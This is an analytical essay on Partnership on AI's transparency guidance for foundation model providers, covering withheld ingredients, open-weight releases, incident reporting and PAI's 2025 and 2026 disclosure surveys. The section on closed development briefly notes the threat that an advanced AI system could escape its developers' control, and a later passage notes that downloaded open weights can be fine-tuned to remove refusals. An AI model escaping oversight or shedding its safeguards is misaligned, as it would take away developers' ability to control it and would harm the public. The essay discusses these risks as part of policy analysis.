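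The argument is much stronger for some ingredients than for others. An exact account of a new training method, or of the data that made a model good at virology, could save an imitator months of work. From the total amount of compute, the imitator could learn roughly how much to spend, but not what to do. Belfield makes a similar point about the location of the largest computing clusters, which he expects to become obvious anyway because of their size and power supply. PAI applies the same exception to every ingredient.

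Companies have other reasons to withhold these facts. According to Belfield, they may consider compute commercially sensitive because it reveals their costs, and they have often called training data commercially sensitive too. He also mentions the allegation that more openness about data could reveal scraped copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. PAI's exception doesn't cover trade secrets or legal risk. But because the provider decides whether there is enough risk of harm, outsiders would find it hard to tell a security reason from a commercial one.

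*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the opacity of frontier AI development also makes it hard to verify companies' safety claims or establish who is liable when something goes wrong. A company that withholds information about what went into a model is asking the public to trust its conclusions about risk without seeing much of the evidence for them.

The exception also depends on how novel a model is rather than how dangerous it is. For advanced models, whether open or behind an API, the guidance includes no exception for harm in the key ingredient list. The maker of a small virus model, which counts as advanced, should therefore publish its full list, while the maker of a new general-purpose chatbot may withhold its parameter count. If the purpose is to prevent misuse, PAI should have based the exception on what the information would help people do, regardless of the type of model.

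In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Belfield discusses, sixteen companies promised in 2024 to be transparent about how they assess and manage risks, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". This exception is broader than PAI's, which does not include commercial secrets. However, the companies also agreed that they should share more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". PAI does not ask providers to share the information they withhold with anyone else.

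The UK government takes much the same approach as the 2024 commitments. The government would get the full version and the public a redacted one. It also warns companies against rules so strict that they lead to "excessive opacity", and suggests that an independent panel of experts could oversee decisions about what to share. As an example of this approach, Belfield says a company could tell the public whether it considers its security for a training run sufficient, and give its government the details.

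In a later blog post, *Transparency Through Documentation*, Partnership on AI says that users' private information and some security flaws should not be public, and that shared standards can balance transparency, safety and confidentiality. It doesn't say how to decide a particular case.

PAI could improve its guidance simply by asking providers to state what they have left out. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, an article by an individual researcher, accepts that some redactions are legitimate but argues that a public document should let the reader see "what remains inaccessible". Under PAI's text, a provider can omit an ingredient without mentioning it, and readers can't tell whether the company judged the information too dangerous to publish or just didn't include it. Stating "we have withheld our training method for security reasons and shared it with the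 government" would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker.

On balance, some exception is justified for frontier models. PAI's version is too loose because it covers facts that carry little risk, and readers can't tell when a provider has used it.

### Documentation for downstream developers

Companies that build products on a foundation model need to know what it is suitable for and where it fails. A hospital software company, for example, should know whether the provider tested the model on medical questions. PAI asks providers of advanced and frontier models to give these companies documentation on suitable uses, limitations, steps to reduce risk and safe development practices. It also asks providers to follow accepted industry standards when writing the documentation.

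The wording for specialized models is a little strange. As a baseline, documentation should follow industry standards, but providing documentation on uses and limitations is only recommended. A provider could write nothing for downstream developers without clearly violating either provision. PAI probably meant that specialized models need less explanation because their uses are narrow.

For research releases, PAI puts a shorter version of the downstream documentation guideline under the guideline on safeguards instead of listing it separately. It is a recommended practice for specialized models ("if necessary") and advanced models, and a baseline practice for frontier models. This makes sense because a research release is meant for others to build on, and they are more likely to be surprised by a frontier model.

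Some of the information in the downstream documentation will also be in the public report, which covers intended uses, risks and limitations. The public report is meant to help people judge the model and the company, whereas developers use the downstream documentation as instructions. PAI recommends working with developers and civil society groups on standards for this documentation, for instance by asking them what safe development checklists should contain. Its readers have a practical need for it, unlike those of the pre-systems card, so they are likely to notice if it is missing or wrong.

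### What closed development leaves out

No tier for closed development has a guideline on public reporting or downstream documentation. For specialized and advanced models, PAI also drops the line about keeping a record of internal evaluations. Providers should still test these models and deal with any risks they find, but PAI doesn't ask them to document that work.

Providers of frontier models in closed development should keep the record and integrate insights from it "in public reporting per guidance below", but no guidance on public reporting follows. In the 2024 checklist for the same tier, Partnership on AI refers twice to advice on public reporting further down, once for internal evaluations and once for red-team findings, but that advice is also missing.

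These references are probably left over from the checklist for models behind an API, which someone seems to have shortened to make the closed one. The 2024 checklist has "Closed Development" on its first page, but its release-type box defines restricted API access. The references are therefore probably not a request for a public report, but they leave a provider unsure whether to disclose red-team findings for a model that the public cannot use, and in what form.

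The two versions also differ on what a closed frontier provider should share. On the website, the red-teaming guideline has no practice on disclosing findings, and the provider only has to monitor its environmental impact. The baseline in the 2024 checklist includes disclosing red-team findings and reporting environmental impacts. Both versions recommend that the provider publicly share information about its internal governance and risk management, which is useful but need not reveal anything about the model.

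There are reasons to ask for less. A closed model has no outside users or developers who need instructions, and a public report could reveal an unannounced product. A report on a specialized model with little potential for misuse would have few readers. PAI's guidance is also mainly about deployment, so most of its requests naturally begin when a model reaches the public.

These reasons are much weaker for frontier models. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that the risks begin during development, since an advanced system could escape its developers' control or someone could steal it. The British government also warns that a high-risk system may cause harm if it leaks or during "internal deployment", when a company uses the model itself. All of these harms could occur without a public release. PAI could have asked developers to report confidentially to a regulator or an outside expert if publishing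 a full report would reveal too much.

The pre-systems card could have filled part of this gap, because it covers the period before release and PAI intended it for regulators and experts. But PAI dropped the card from the 2024 checklist when it restored the security advice that the card's text had replaced on the website. PAI may originally have wanted both and removed the card by accident.

Dropping the card also creates a timing problem. A company that develops a frontier model in-house and later opens an API would start with the closed checklist. It would first see the card on the restricted list, where PAI asks for it "before research begins", but by then the model would already exist.

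## Why open-weight releases are treated differently

After release, the provider of an open model has fewer ways to follow PAI's guidelines than a company with an API. Through an API, a company can check who its users are, limit their requests and block them at any time, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues explain in *Beyond Release* (2025). A company that publishes the weights has no such control over downloaded copies. People can run them privately and fine-tune them to remove the safeguards, and the company can't take them back.

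Partnership on AI (PAI) changes several guidelines for open-weight models. It asks the provider of a frontier model behind an API to decide in advance when it would restrict, suspend or permanently retire the model. The provider of an open advanced model can only decide when it would stop hosting the model or change the licence. PAI notes that this provider will "in effect be unable to decommission" systems that others have built on the weights. Monitoring an open model mostly means reading what people write about it in forums and on sites such as GitHub.

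The documents a provider publishes at release matter more for open-weight models. If a company finds a flaw in a model behind an API, it can fix the model for everyone and correct the documentation. For an open model, it can publish a new version and a warning, but people who miss the warning or don't want the fix will keep using the old copy. PAI also makes it a baseline practice for providers of open advanced models to test before release whether fine-tuning could defeat the safeguards. PAI only recommends this test for open specialized models.

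Developers lose less control over very large models, because few people can run them at home. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the chips needed to run DeepSeek v3, a large open-weight model, cost at least $256,000. Many people instead use such models through a hosting company, which can monitor users much as the provider of a closed model would. Srikumar and colleagues say it is unclear how many users prefer this to running a model themselves. Such monitoring does little to stop a well-funded attacker, who can buy or rent the hardware.

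### PAI's advice on frontier models

For open frontier models, Partnership on AI gives two short paragraphs of advice instead of a list of guidelines. It says providers should "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they have confidence in their risk management. Open access "may become viable" as practices mature, if providers demonstrate adequate safeguards.

Partnership on AI (PAI) explained its caution in more detail in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments on open-weight models. PAI responded that frontier models bring more "unknown unknowns" because dangerous capabilities can emerge in them unexpectedly. A provider that discovers such a capability in a model it offers through an API can still limit access to it.

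Srikumar and colleagues describe a possible staged release in which a provider starts with a few trusted partners, then lets in more researchers and developers, and finally opens the model to everyone. The provider studies the effects at each stage before deciding whether to continue. It could also publish other components, such as the architecture, training data or safety tools, and keep the weights private. Neither approach is completely safe, because the weights could leak even from a limited release.

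PAI's advice against initial open release is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in the guidance. A provider that follows the advice starts with the 22 guidelines for restricted access but has no list to follow when it later publishes the weights. There is also no list for a provider that publishes the weights at once, so PAI doesn't tell it which documents to publish with the riskiest kind of release. PAI could have given the same advice and still listed the minimum documentation for companies that go ahead anyway.

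PAI also doesn't say which safeguards would be adequate or who should judge them. In the July 2024 paper, Srikumar and colleagues acknowledged that risk thresholds that might weigh against open release "are not yet articulated". They wanted researchers to identify the test results that should make a provider pause.

The same paper and Partnership on AI's November 2024 checklist for open advanced models restate the advice more narrowly, for models that show self-learning beyond that of current AI or act directly in the real world. Neither mentions models that are much more capable than the rest. The narrower wording may be a loose paraphrase, since the website still gives the advice for all frontier models.

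### Dividing the documentation work

According to Partnership on AI's November 2024 blog post, people pointed out in public comments on the 2023 guidance that responsibility extends beyond model providers as models become easier to obtain and adapt. The July 2024 paper from the workshop with GitHub sets out 15 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to harm, and the November checklist repeats them almost word for word.

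Each measure has one or more main actors, and many also have a "secondary actor" that should "consider, adapt, or support" the measure. The table shows the measures that involve documents or reporting.

| Actor | Main role | Secondary role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Evaluation records, model card and other guidance for developers, licence, policy on withdrawing the model, incident channels, usage reports | None |
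| Adapter, who fine-tunes the model | None | Evaluation records, guidance for developers, policy on withdrawing the model, incident channels |
| Hosting service | Review of model documentation, policy on withdrawing the model, incident channels, usage reports | None |
| Application developer | Labels on AI-generated content, incident channels, usage reports | Evaluations |

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a general chatbot, and a university fine-tunes it to answer medical questions. The company writes a model card with the chatbot's intended uses, its limitations, ways to reduce misuse and advice on building with it safely. Fine-tuning makes parts of the card out of date. Srikumar and colleagues note that it can make a model safer or less safe, so the company's test results may no longer hold. The university should update the card with its own data, tests and warnings. This step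 follows from the adapter's secondary role in writing guidance for developers, though PAI does not state it explicitly.

The university then uploads its version to a hosting service such as Hugging Face. The host could check whether the documentation clearly and fully covers training data, architecture, performance and known limitations or biases. It could also check whether the advice to developers is adequate and whether the documents show appropriate testing. Partnership on AI suggests making these checks during ongoing moderation or, for models that meet "specific criteria", before upload. It doesn't say what the criteria are, but suggests that the host publish its checklist.

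This division of work makes sense because the company can't describe a medical model it has never seen. But the checklist's wording is weak. The website lists providing documentation to downstream developers as a baseline practice for open advanced models, while the checklist says that providers "can" do it and hosts "could" review it. Srikumar and colleagues themselves cite studies suggesting that responsibilities can go unmet when many organisations share them, and optional tasks spread over four kinds of organisation do little to prevent that.

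### The difficulties PAI lists

Partnership on AI (PAI) acknowledges that some of these measures are hard to carry out. A responsible AI licence forbids harmful uses, but people can easily share an open model beyond the provider's control. Usually only the rights holder or someone acting for it can enforce the licence, and enforcement costs money. Such licences also conflict with the open-source norm against restricting what people do with software. PAI worries that they could push users towards models with fewer restrictions, which would reduce use of the safest models and investment in them.

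Hosts have some power over people who upload models, because uploaders have accounts, but much less over people who only download them. Reviewing models before upload is awkward for developers who release many small revisions or work in public from the start. It could also turn the host into "a publisher rather than a neutral platform", with more responsibility for what it carries.

The number of uploads would be another problem. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) counts about 1.6 million repositories with AI components on its site. Staff could not read the documentation for all of them closely, so a host would need to automate checks or review only the most capable models. GitHub also had an interest in the outcome, since it is a host and helped run the workshop. The concern about publishers is still fair, but a host is likely to feel it more strongly than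 the people a badly documented model could harm.

Some of the technical measures are also immature. PAI wants safeguards that users cannot easily remove, but says that research on them is at an early stage. It adds that internal red-teaming may miss some kinds of misuse, and that outside evaluation needs more skilled evaluators to be fully effective. These limits are particularly serious for open models because their documentation depends heavily on pre-release tests.

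### A higher bar or a comparison with what already exists

People who want stricter treatment of open models usually begin with the fact that release is irreversible. The checklist quotes a suggestion that open models should face "a higher bar" than proprietary ones when providers assess how people could misuse them, because there are fewer ways to limit harm after release. Critics of open release also argue that a model's flaws spread into everything people build on it, and that fixes do not reliably reach those products. They think companies could achieve much of what people want from openness by giving researchers and auditors special access.

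*Considerations for governing open foundation models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and older technologies. If a closed chatbot and a search engine already give the same dangerous advice, releasing an open model that also gives it adds little risk.

PAI largely took this side in its answer to NTIA, recommending special restrictions on open models only where the best available evidence shows that they pose a risk closed models do not, or a higher one. It also supported an open letter in favour of openness led by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology. That August, PAI's chief executive, Finlay, and Mozilla's president, Surman, published the article *Innovation & Safety Are Products of Open Source* (2024).

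In the same answer, PAI defended its advice against releasing the weights of frontier models straight away. It said open models can be riskier, especially at the frontier, because a release is irreversible and use is hard to monitor. PAI wants evidence before governments restrict open models, but it advises providers to wait when that evidence doesn't exist yet. These positions are in some tension, but they are compatible because a voluntary delay is much less burdensome than a legal ban, and a company can end the delay once it has tested the model.

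Marginal risk is a good test for deciding whether to restrict a release if the comparison is fair. If a closed model could help with a cyberattack but its provider blocks most people who ask, an open model with the same ability adds more risk than a comparison of test scores would show. Comparing each new model with the last one released can also understate risk, because many small increases can add up to a large one.

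Stricter requirements for testing and documentation are easier to justify than stricter requirements for release. They need not stop anyone from publishing weights, and they directly address the problem that the provider has only one chance to get the release right.

Supporters of open models also argue that openness is itself a form of transparency. Outside researchers can test the weights directly, without the company's permission. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, which shows that fuller openness is possible. For most open models, though, downloading the weights does not replace a key ingredient list or a record of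 the company's own tests.

### Open models in 2026

The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla puts the average at about four months. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

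PAI's capability test for frontier models is relative to the state of the art, so models that are months behind don't meet it. Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, is a useful test case for the whole definition.

| PAI's frontier question | Mistral Large 4 |
| --- | --- |
| Is it significantly more capable than the state of the art? | No. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 on 78% of prompts. |
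| Does its size or computing power greatly exceed current standards? | Probably not. Mistral trained it on 4,000 chips for about two months and calls this modest next to larger US laboratories. |
| Does it show self-learning beyond current AI? | Probably not. |
| Does the provider let it act directly in the real world? | Arguably yes. Mistral promotes it for coding agents, including ones that work in a terminal. |

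The coding comparison comes from Mistral's own release page. If the last answer is yes, the model counts as frontier under the website's wording, and PAI advises against an open release at first. Otherwise it is an advanced model, and PAI lists 19 guidelines for releasing it openly.

Mistral released Large 4 in stages, although there is no sign that it was following PAI's guidance. It opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights about three weeks later, after testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities, as Franzen reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). The weights were available by 29 October, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

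Mistral also kept training the model during those three weeks, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a terminal, rose from 28% to 41%. People who tried only the early preview tested a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral released. PAI could strengthen its advice on staged rollout by asking providers to repeat the important tests on the final weights and publish the results.

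Mistral Large 4 also illustrates both sides of the dispute over open-weight releases. It scored 51% on a test of finding, reproducing and fixing security flaws, which are skills useful to both attackers and defenders. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, scored 57%, so on this measure Mistral's release added little to what people could already download. Mistral reports that its model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate among the open models it tested. But that rate applies to the model as released, and someone who downloads it can try to train the refusals away.

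The delay between closed and open models could be a reason for PAI to relax its advice. By the time an open model reaches a given level of capability, people have used closed models at that level for several months, and some of the dangers may have become clear. But this evidence only covers how people behave when a company monitors them and can block their accounts, and the company holds most of the records.

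## What is asked after release, and what Partnership on AI found when it checked

Once a model is in use, the company that hosts it can see what people ask it to do and how often they break the company's rules. In its guidelines for this period, PAI mostly asks providers to take some action or notify particular people, and rarely asks them to publish anything. PAI has also checked what providers tell the public about the effects of their models. In surveys from early 2025 and April 2026, it found that some companies had begun to share more about how people use their models, but the public still learned little about harm.

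### Acting, notifying and publishing

The table separates what Partnership on AI (PAI) asks providers to do from what it asks them to disclose. It follows the lists on PAI's website and includes the societal impact guidelines that involve disclosure or feedback. Some of those guidelines also apply before release.

| Guideline | Baseline action | Baseline disclosure | Recommended disclosure | Tiers |
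| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Watch for misuse, unfairness and other problems, and prepare a response | Tell partners about significant incidents (not for research releases) | Explain how the monitoring works | All open, restricted and research tiers; entirely optional for specialized models |
| Incident reporting | Give outsiders and staff a way to report incidents | Tell regulators and partners about critical incidents | Give anonymised data to shared incident-tracking projects | Advanced: open, restricted. Frontier: restricted |
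| Decommissioning | Set criteria for withdrawing the model | None | None | Advanced: open, restricted. Frontier: restricted, research |
| Usage transparency reports | Help develop reporting standards | None | Publish periodic reports on usage and violations | Advanced: open, restricted. Frontier: restricted |
| Third-party inspection | Help develop auditing methods | Give outside researchers enough information to assess the model and its data | None | Specialized: restricted. Frontier: restricted. Entirely optional for advanced: open, restricted |
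| Environmental impacts | Measure energy use, emissions and other costs | Report the impacts | Give application developers ways to measure or disclose theirs | Advanced: open, restricted, research. Frontier: restricted, research; measurement only for closed |
| Labour sourcing | Pay data workers above a living wage and give them clear instructions | None | Disclose new types of labour (not for closed or research tiers) | All tiers with a list |
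| Severe labour-market risks | Set thresholds and assess the risks | Share findings and methods | None | Frontier: restricted |
| Human rights | Assess impacts before release | None | Publish risks, methods and responses | Advanced: open, restricted. Frontier: restricted |
| Synthetic content | Provide ways to label AI-generated media | Explain the choice of method | None | Advanced: open, restricted. Frontier: restricted. Shorter version for their research releases |
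| User feedback | Provide feedback channels | None | None | Specialized: open, restricted. Advanced: open, restricted. Frontier: restricted |

The baseline practices do not include telling the public how people have misused a model since its release. A provider that followed only the baseline practices for a frontier model behind an API would report its energy use and any severe risks to jobs, but it could keep its records of rule-breaking private.

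### Monitoring, incidents and withdrawal

PAI asks the provider of an advanced or frontier model behind an API to continuously monitor the model's performance, fairness, unintended uses and misuse. For frontier models, the provider should also monitor the risks of combining the model with others. PAI also asks the provider to have a process for responding to problems, which includes notifying "partners" of significant incidents. It doesn't say who the partners are, but they could be business customers, hosting companies or other AI developers.

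For frontier models, PAI also recommends that the provider assess the model's real-world impact, for example with outside researchers. Such an assessment would probably produce some of the most useful information about a released model, but PAI doesn't ask the provider to publish the results.

Under the incident reporting guideline, providers should tell "appropriate regulators and partners" about critical incidents "according to established criteria". PAI doesn't define a critical incident or say who establishes the criteria. It also sets no deadline, unlike some recent laws. If someone used a chatbot to write malware and attacked a hospital with it, the provider could follow the baseline completely by telling a regulator and its cloud host, without ever disclosing the attack publicly.

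PAI's list for frontier research releases includes monitoring but not incident reporting. A laboratory that discovers people misusing its frontier demonstration should therefore respond, but PAI doesn't ask it to tell a regulator. This seems to be a gap, since the risk comes mainly from what the model can do, not from whether the laboratory is selling it.

In the decommissioning guideline for models behind an API, restricting a model means limiting it to fewer uses or applications, and suspending it means stopping all use while the provider fixes a problem. For frontier research releases, PAI mentions only permanent retirement. In the guideline, PAI does not ask providers to publish their criteria for withdrawing a model or to warn users beforehand, though a company that has built a product on the model would want both. PAI does recommend that providers keep monitoring retired models for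 security vulnerabilities and effects on others.

### Usage transparency reports

A usage transparency report would give the public regular figures on how people use a model and how often they violate its rules. PAI recommends such reports for advanced models, whether open or behind an API, and for frontier models behind an API. The reports should aggregate the data and protect users' privacy. Under the much weaker baseline, providers should "participate in collaborative initiatives" with industry, civil society and academia to agree on standards for reporting.

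The baseline is the same for frontier and advanced models, so developers of more capable models don't face a stronger request to publish. It is also very easy to meet, because a company could attend meetings about a standard for years without releasing any figures. The guidance sets no deadline for creating the standard. Even the recommended reports depend on it, because they should follow "established standards".

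There was a reasonable case for starting this way, because in 2023 providers had no common way to count usage or violations. Raw numbers can also mislead, since a company that looks harder for abuse will find more of it and may appear to have a worse problem than one that barely looks. A standard could require companies to explain their detection methods along with their totals.

But PAI asked for a public report at release before there was a standard for one. It could have done the same for usage reports, asking for a simple report first and improving the format later.

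### Inspection, the environment and labour

Under the guideline on third-party inspection, providers should give academics and civil society groups "sufficient transparency into models and datasets" to assess them independently. They should also help develop ways to audit models in particular settings, such as a specific industry. PAI notes that robust outside auditing "remains an open challenge".

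For frontier models, this request goes further than the public report, whose key ingredient list omits dataset documentation. A provider could follow both by showing researchers information about its data and leaving it out of the public report. For advanced models, the public list includes dataset documentation, but inspection is optional.

The environmental guideline covers energy use, carbon emissions and "other metrics". For research releases and models behind an API, providers should report on both developing the model and running it. For open advanced models, PAI asks them to report only on development, which makes sense because other people run the copies. PAI doesn't specify units, a reporting period or a method, so two providers could follow the guideline and still publish figures that can't be compared.

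PAI's guidance on labour sourcing covers the people who label training data and check a model's outputs, work that PAI calls data enrichment. It asks providers to pay these workers above the local living wage, or hire contractors that do, and to let workers opt out of tasks and report problems. PAI asks this in every tier that has a list, including closed development.

However, the baseline doesn't include publishing wages, the number of workers or the names of contractors. PAI recommends disclosing only new types of labour, such as red-teaming. Outsiders therefore can't check whether workers are paid a living wage unless workers or journalists report the pay.

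The guideline on severe labour-market risks concerns people who might lose work because of a model. The provider consults experts and affected communities, then decides how severe a risk must be before it warrants disclosure. PAI doesn't clearly say whether the provider should publish a finding that falls below that threshold. If the provider doesn't have to, readers can't tell whether a company that publishes nothing found little risk or never looked.

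### How PAI carried out its first survey

Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, reviewed what 12 providers had disclosed by November 2024 about the effects of their released models. They started from PAI's guidance, especially the guideline on transparency reporting standards. A working group with 18 organisations, a questionnaire with 13 responses and a workshop helped them choose four practices:

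- sharing information on how people use models
- enabling and sharing research on effects on society
- reporting incidents and disclosing policy violations
- sharing user feedback

They divided these practices into 18 smaller activities, which they call processes. To keep the project manageable, they left out some other practices, including sharing information on updates and decommissioning.

Partnership on AI classed seven of the providers as open: the Allen Institute for AI, BigCode, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and Stability AI. The five with restricted models were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection and OpenAI. The selection included only models created in the United States and Europe.

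For each process, Pratt and Tanjaya searched public documents for evidence and decided whether each provider had adopted it. They rated adoption across the group as "none" for no adopters, "low" for one to three, "medium" for four to six and "high" for seven or more. A process with only partial adopters could also be rated "low". They asked every provider to correct the findings and add information, but Inflection, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI didn't respond. They published their evidence in a spreadsheet, so other people can check the ratings.

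This method works fairly well for finding out what the public can see, but it is much less useful for learning what companies do privately. A provider that reported every serious incident to a regulator but published nothing could look the same as one that reported nothing. The ratings don't measure quality. As Pratt and Tanjaya acknowledge, two companies may both say they monitor for violations but use systems with very different error rates. The survey also didn't test whether published figures were accurate or whether publishing them led to any change.

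The survey is also a poor test of whether providers meet PAI's minimum. Of the six practices from the 2023 guidance that the report builds on, five are recommended and only one, reporting on environmental impacts, is in the baseline. A company could score badly and still meet that minimum. Joining PAI's working group was arguably enough to meet the baseline on usage reports, since the baseline only calls for companies to take part in such efforts.

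Microsoft, IBM, Meta, Google and the Allen Institute, five of the 12 providers, had staff in the working group. Contributors sent more than 100 comments and suggestions on the draft, and PAI accepted the vast majority but kept the final say. Some of the companies also fund PAI. These ties are a fair reason for caution, but the findings are not very flattering to the industry, so the companies probably didn't soften them much.

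Another problem is that PAI was grading how widely its own ideas had been adopted. A low rating means that few providers were doing what PAI recommends, but it doesn't show that the lack of disclosure caused harm. A high rating wouldn't show that the guidance had any influence either. The survey's main example of good usage reporting comes from Anthropic, which is not on PAI's list of partners.

### What the first survey found

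Pratt and Tanjaya rated 17 of the 18 processes. They left out surveys of downstream use because model providers may not play a key role in them.

| Practice | None | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usage | Tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders; watermarks or other identifiers | Aggregate usage statistics; information on downstream applications | | |
| Societal impact research | | Reporting on labour, the environment and synthetic content (three processes) | Access for outside researchers | Commitments of funding and resources |
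| Incidents and violations | Systematic reporting of incidents to a third party | Summaries of incidents and violations | Monitoring for incidents; monitoring for violations | |
| User feedback | | Explaining what happens after feedback; incentives to give it | Summaries of feedback | Feedback channels |

Eleven of the 17 ratings were "none" or "low". Providers did better at collecting information than at sharing it. Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where companies had a business reason to act, such as using user feedback to train their models.

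Anthropic built Clio, a tool that automatically analyses conversations with its Claude models without exposing individual users' data. Pratt and Tanjaya compare it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for in aggregate. Anthropic published an initial analysis of one million conversations, broken down by use and language, and its Economic Index uses Claude data to study AI's effects on work. This shows that a company hosting its own model can publish useful figures before the industry agrees on a standard.

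Most others shared much less. Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI had said explicitly that they did not share usage data externally. Meta reported that use of its Llama models through its main cloud partners more than doubled between May and July 2024, which shows that demand grew but not what people used the models for. Much of the information on downstream applications consisted of customer stories, which tend to leave out failures.

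Outsiders supplied some of the missing information. The WildChat research project analysed one million interactions with ChatGPT. Wired found that the Telegram bots it reviewed, which make explicit images of people without their consent, had more than four million monthly users. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that providers could count the prompts that lead to such images, so that policymakers could judge how common the problem is and what response would be proportionate.

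**Effects on society.** The "high" rating for funding and resources is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the listed evidence is companies signing the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023. The survey correctly counted these as disclosed commitments, but a signature doesn't show how much a company spent. The evidence for research access is also mixed, since it includes fellowships and grants as well as access to models.

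BigCode, IBM and Meta had disclosed their computing power, energy use and carbon emissions. Stability AI had disclosed its energy use and emissions, and Microsoft only its computing power. PAI rated environmental disclosure "low". Disclosure by four providers would normally earn a "medium", so PAI seems to have treated some of these disclosures as partial.

On labour, companies mostly studied how AI might change jobs or productivity. Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries, and OpenAI worked with the Brookings Institution on American workers. The example about data labellers' working conditions came from journalists at Time, who reported that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. Companies have much less reason to publish research on working conditions themselves.

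**Incidents and violations.** Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere said they monitored for abuse, while Meta and IBM offered tools for others to detect harmful inputs and outputs. But the survey found little evidence that any company published summaries of what it found through monitoring. OpenAI had a public incident page, but it covered performance and outages. In October 2024, Anthropic promised to release some information on internal reports of non-compliance with its safety policy. It had published none by November, though one month was too little time to judge.

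No provider systematically reported AI incidents to a third party. Public databases existed, including the AI Incident Database, which PAI helped found, and one run by the OECD. They relied on users' reports or news stories, so they probably missed incidents that only the company knew about.

**User feedback.** Most providers had feedback channels, often just thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The survey's examples of feedback summaries are mainly discussion forums and a chat server where users post comments, which are public but aren't summaries. Pratt and Tanjaya say that providers typically don't produce summaries, so the "medium" rating is generous. The main incentives for giving feedback were rewards for reporting security flaws, such as Microsoft's payments of $2,000 to $15,000.

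### The 2026 survey

Partnership on AI published its second survey on 29 April 2026, according to its resource list. Pratt and Tanjaya also wrote this survey. They kept the four practices but this time divided them into 19 processes.

*Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the 13 providers. Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek were not in the earlier survey, and BigCode and Inflection have been dropped. The other ten were in both surveys. Adding two Chinese companies is an improvement, since Chinese developers now make many of the best open models. Neither survey covers xAI, which makes Grok, or Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

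Partnership on AI rates the progress of "practice leaders" and the rest of the field separately. The last column of the table gives its main findings on each practice.

| Practice | Leaders | Rest of the field | Main findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usage | Significant | Limited or moderate | Providers that host their own services can study how and why people use models while protecting privacy |
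| Societal impact research | Moderate | Moderate | Providers discuss risks to entry-level workers, but have not published research on worker abuse or labour sourcing; environmental reports differ |
| Incidents and violations | Moderate | Limited | Providers report child sexual abuse material and some security incidents; the prevalence of other misuse is unknown |
| User feedback | Moderate | Moderate | Providers give priority to feedback on security over broader safety concerns |

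The first row has two ratings for the rest of the field because PAI's summary page lists "Limited" in one place and "Moderate" in another. "Limited" fits slightly better with PAI's statement that the rest of the field "often lags" behind the leaders, but that statement covers all four practices, so it doesn't show which rating is correct for usage. Under either rating, the leaders made more progress on usage than the rest of the field.

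These ratings measure progress between 2025 and 2026, whereas the first survey rated how many providers had adopted each process. A company that had published nothing could make significant progress and still disclose very little. The two sets of ratings therefore can't show how far the field moved from "low" to "medium". The providers also changed, which makes a direct comparison harder.

Reporting on usage has improved most clearly. Two company publications show the kind of data now available, though PAI may not have counted them. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) used a privacy-protecting method to analyse more than 100,000 chats in its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. It found that 49% of the conversations supported cognitive work, such as analysing information and solving problems. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares typical businesses with "frontier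 firms", which lead in using AI's advanced features. At frontier firms, 21% of weekly users used plugins, compared with 9% at typical businesses.

Figures like these are useful to employers and economists. They are also good advertising, because they suggest that AI helps with serious work and that other businesses are falling behind. They don't show how many people tried to use the same products for fraud, or how often the products gave bad advice. The companies choose which questions to answer with their data, and outsiders can't run a different analysis on the same conversations.

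This matches PAI's overall conclusion that the public knows more than ever about usage and possible effects on jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Child sexual abuse material is a partial exception, because PAI found that providers report both AI-generated and uploaded material. This suggests companies can count at least some violations when they have a strong enough reason to.

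Like the first survey, this one leaves out what companies report privately. As private reporting grows, regulators could learn much more about incidents while PAI's ratings barely change.

Neither survey tests the main idea of the guidance, that providers should disclose more as their models become more capable and available. PAI applied the same list of processes to every provider. It discussed the special difficulties of open models, but it did not sort its results by tier.

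### Why providers disclose so little

Pratt and Tanjaya give several reasons for the low level of disclosure. One is that providers have no agreed definition of a "serious incident", format for summarising feedback or list of environmental figures to publish. Companies, hosts and application developers can also blame each other when information is missing. Disclosure is better before release because model cards are well established.

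The lack of standards is a good explanation for why reports can't be compared, but a weaker one for publishing nothing. Anthropic published its usage studies without a standard, which gave others an example to build on. PAI accepts this in its general recommendation that companies publish the aggregate information they already have.

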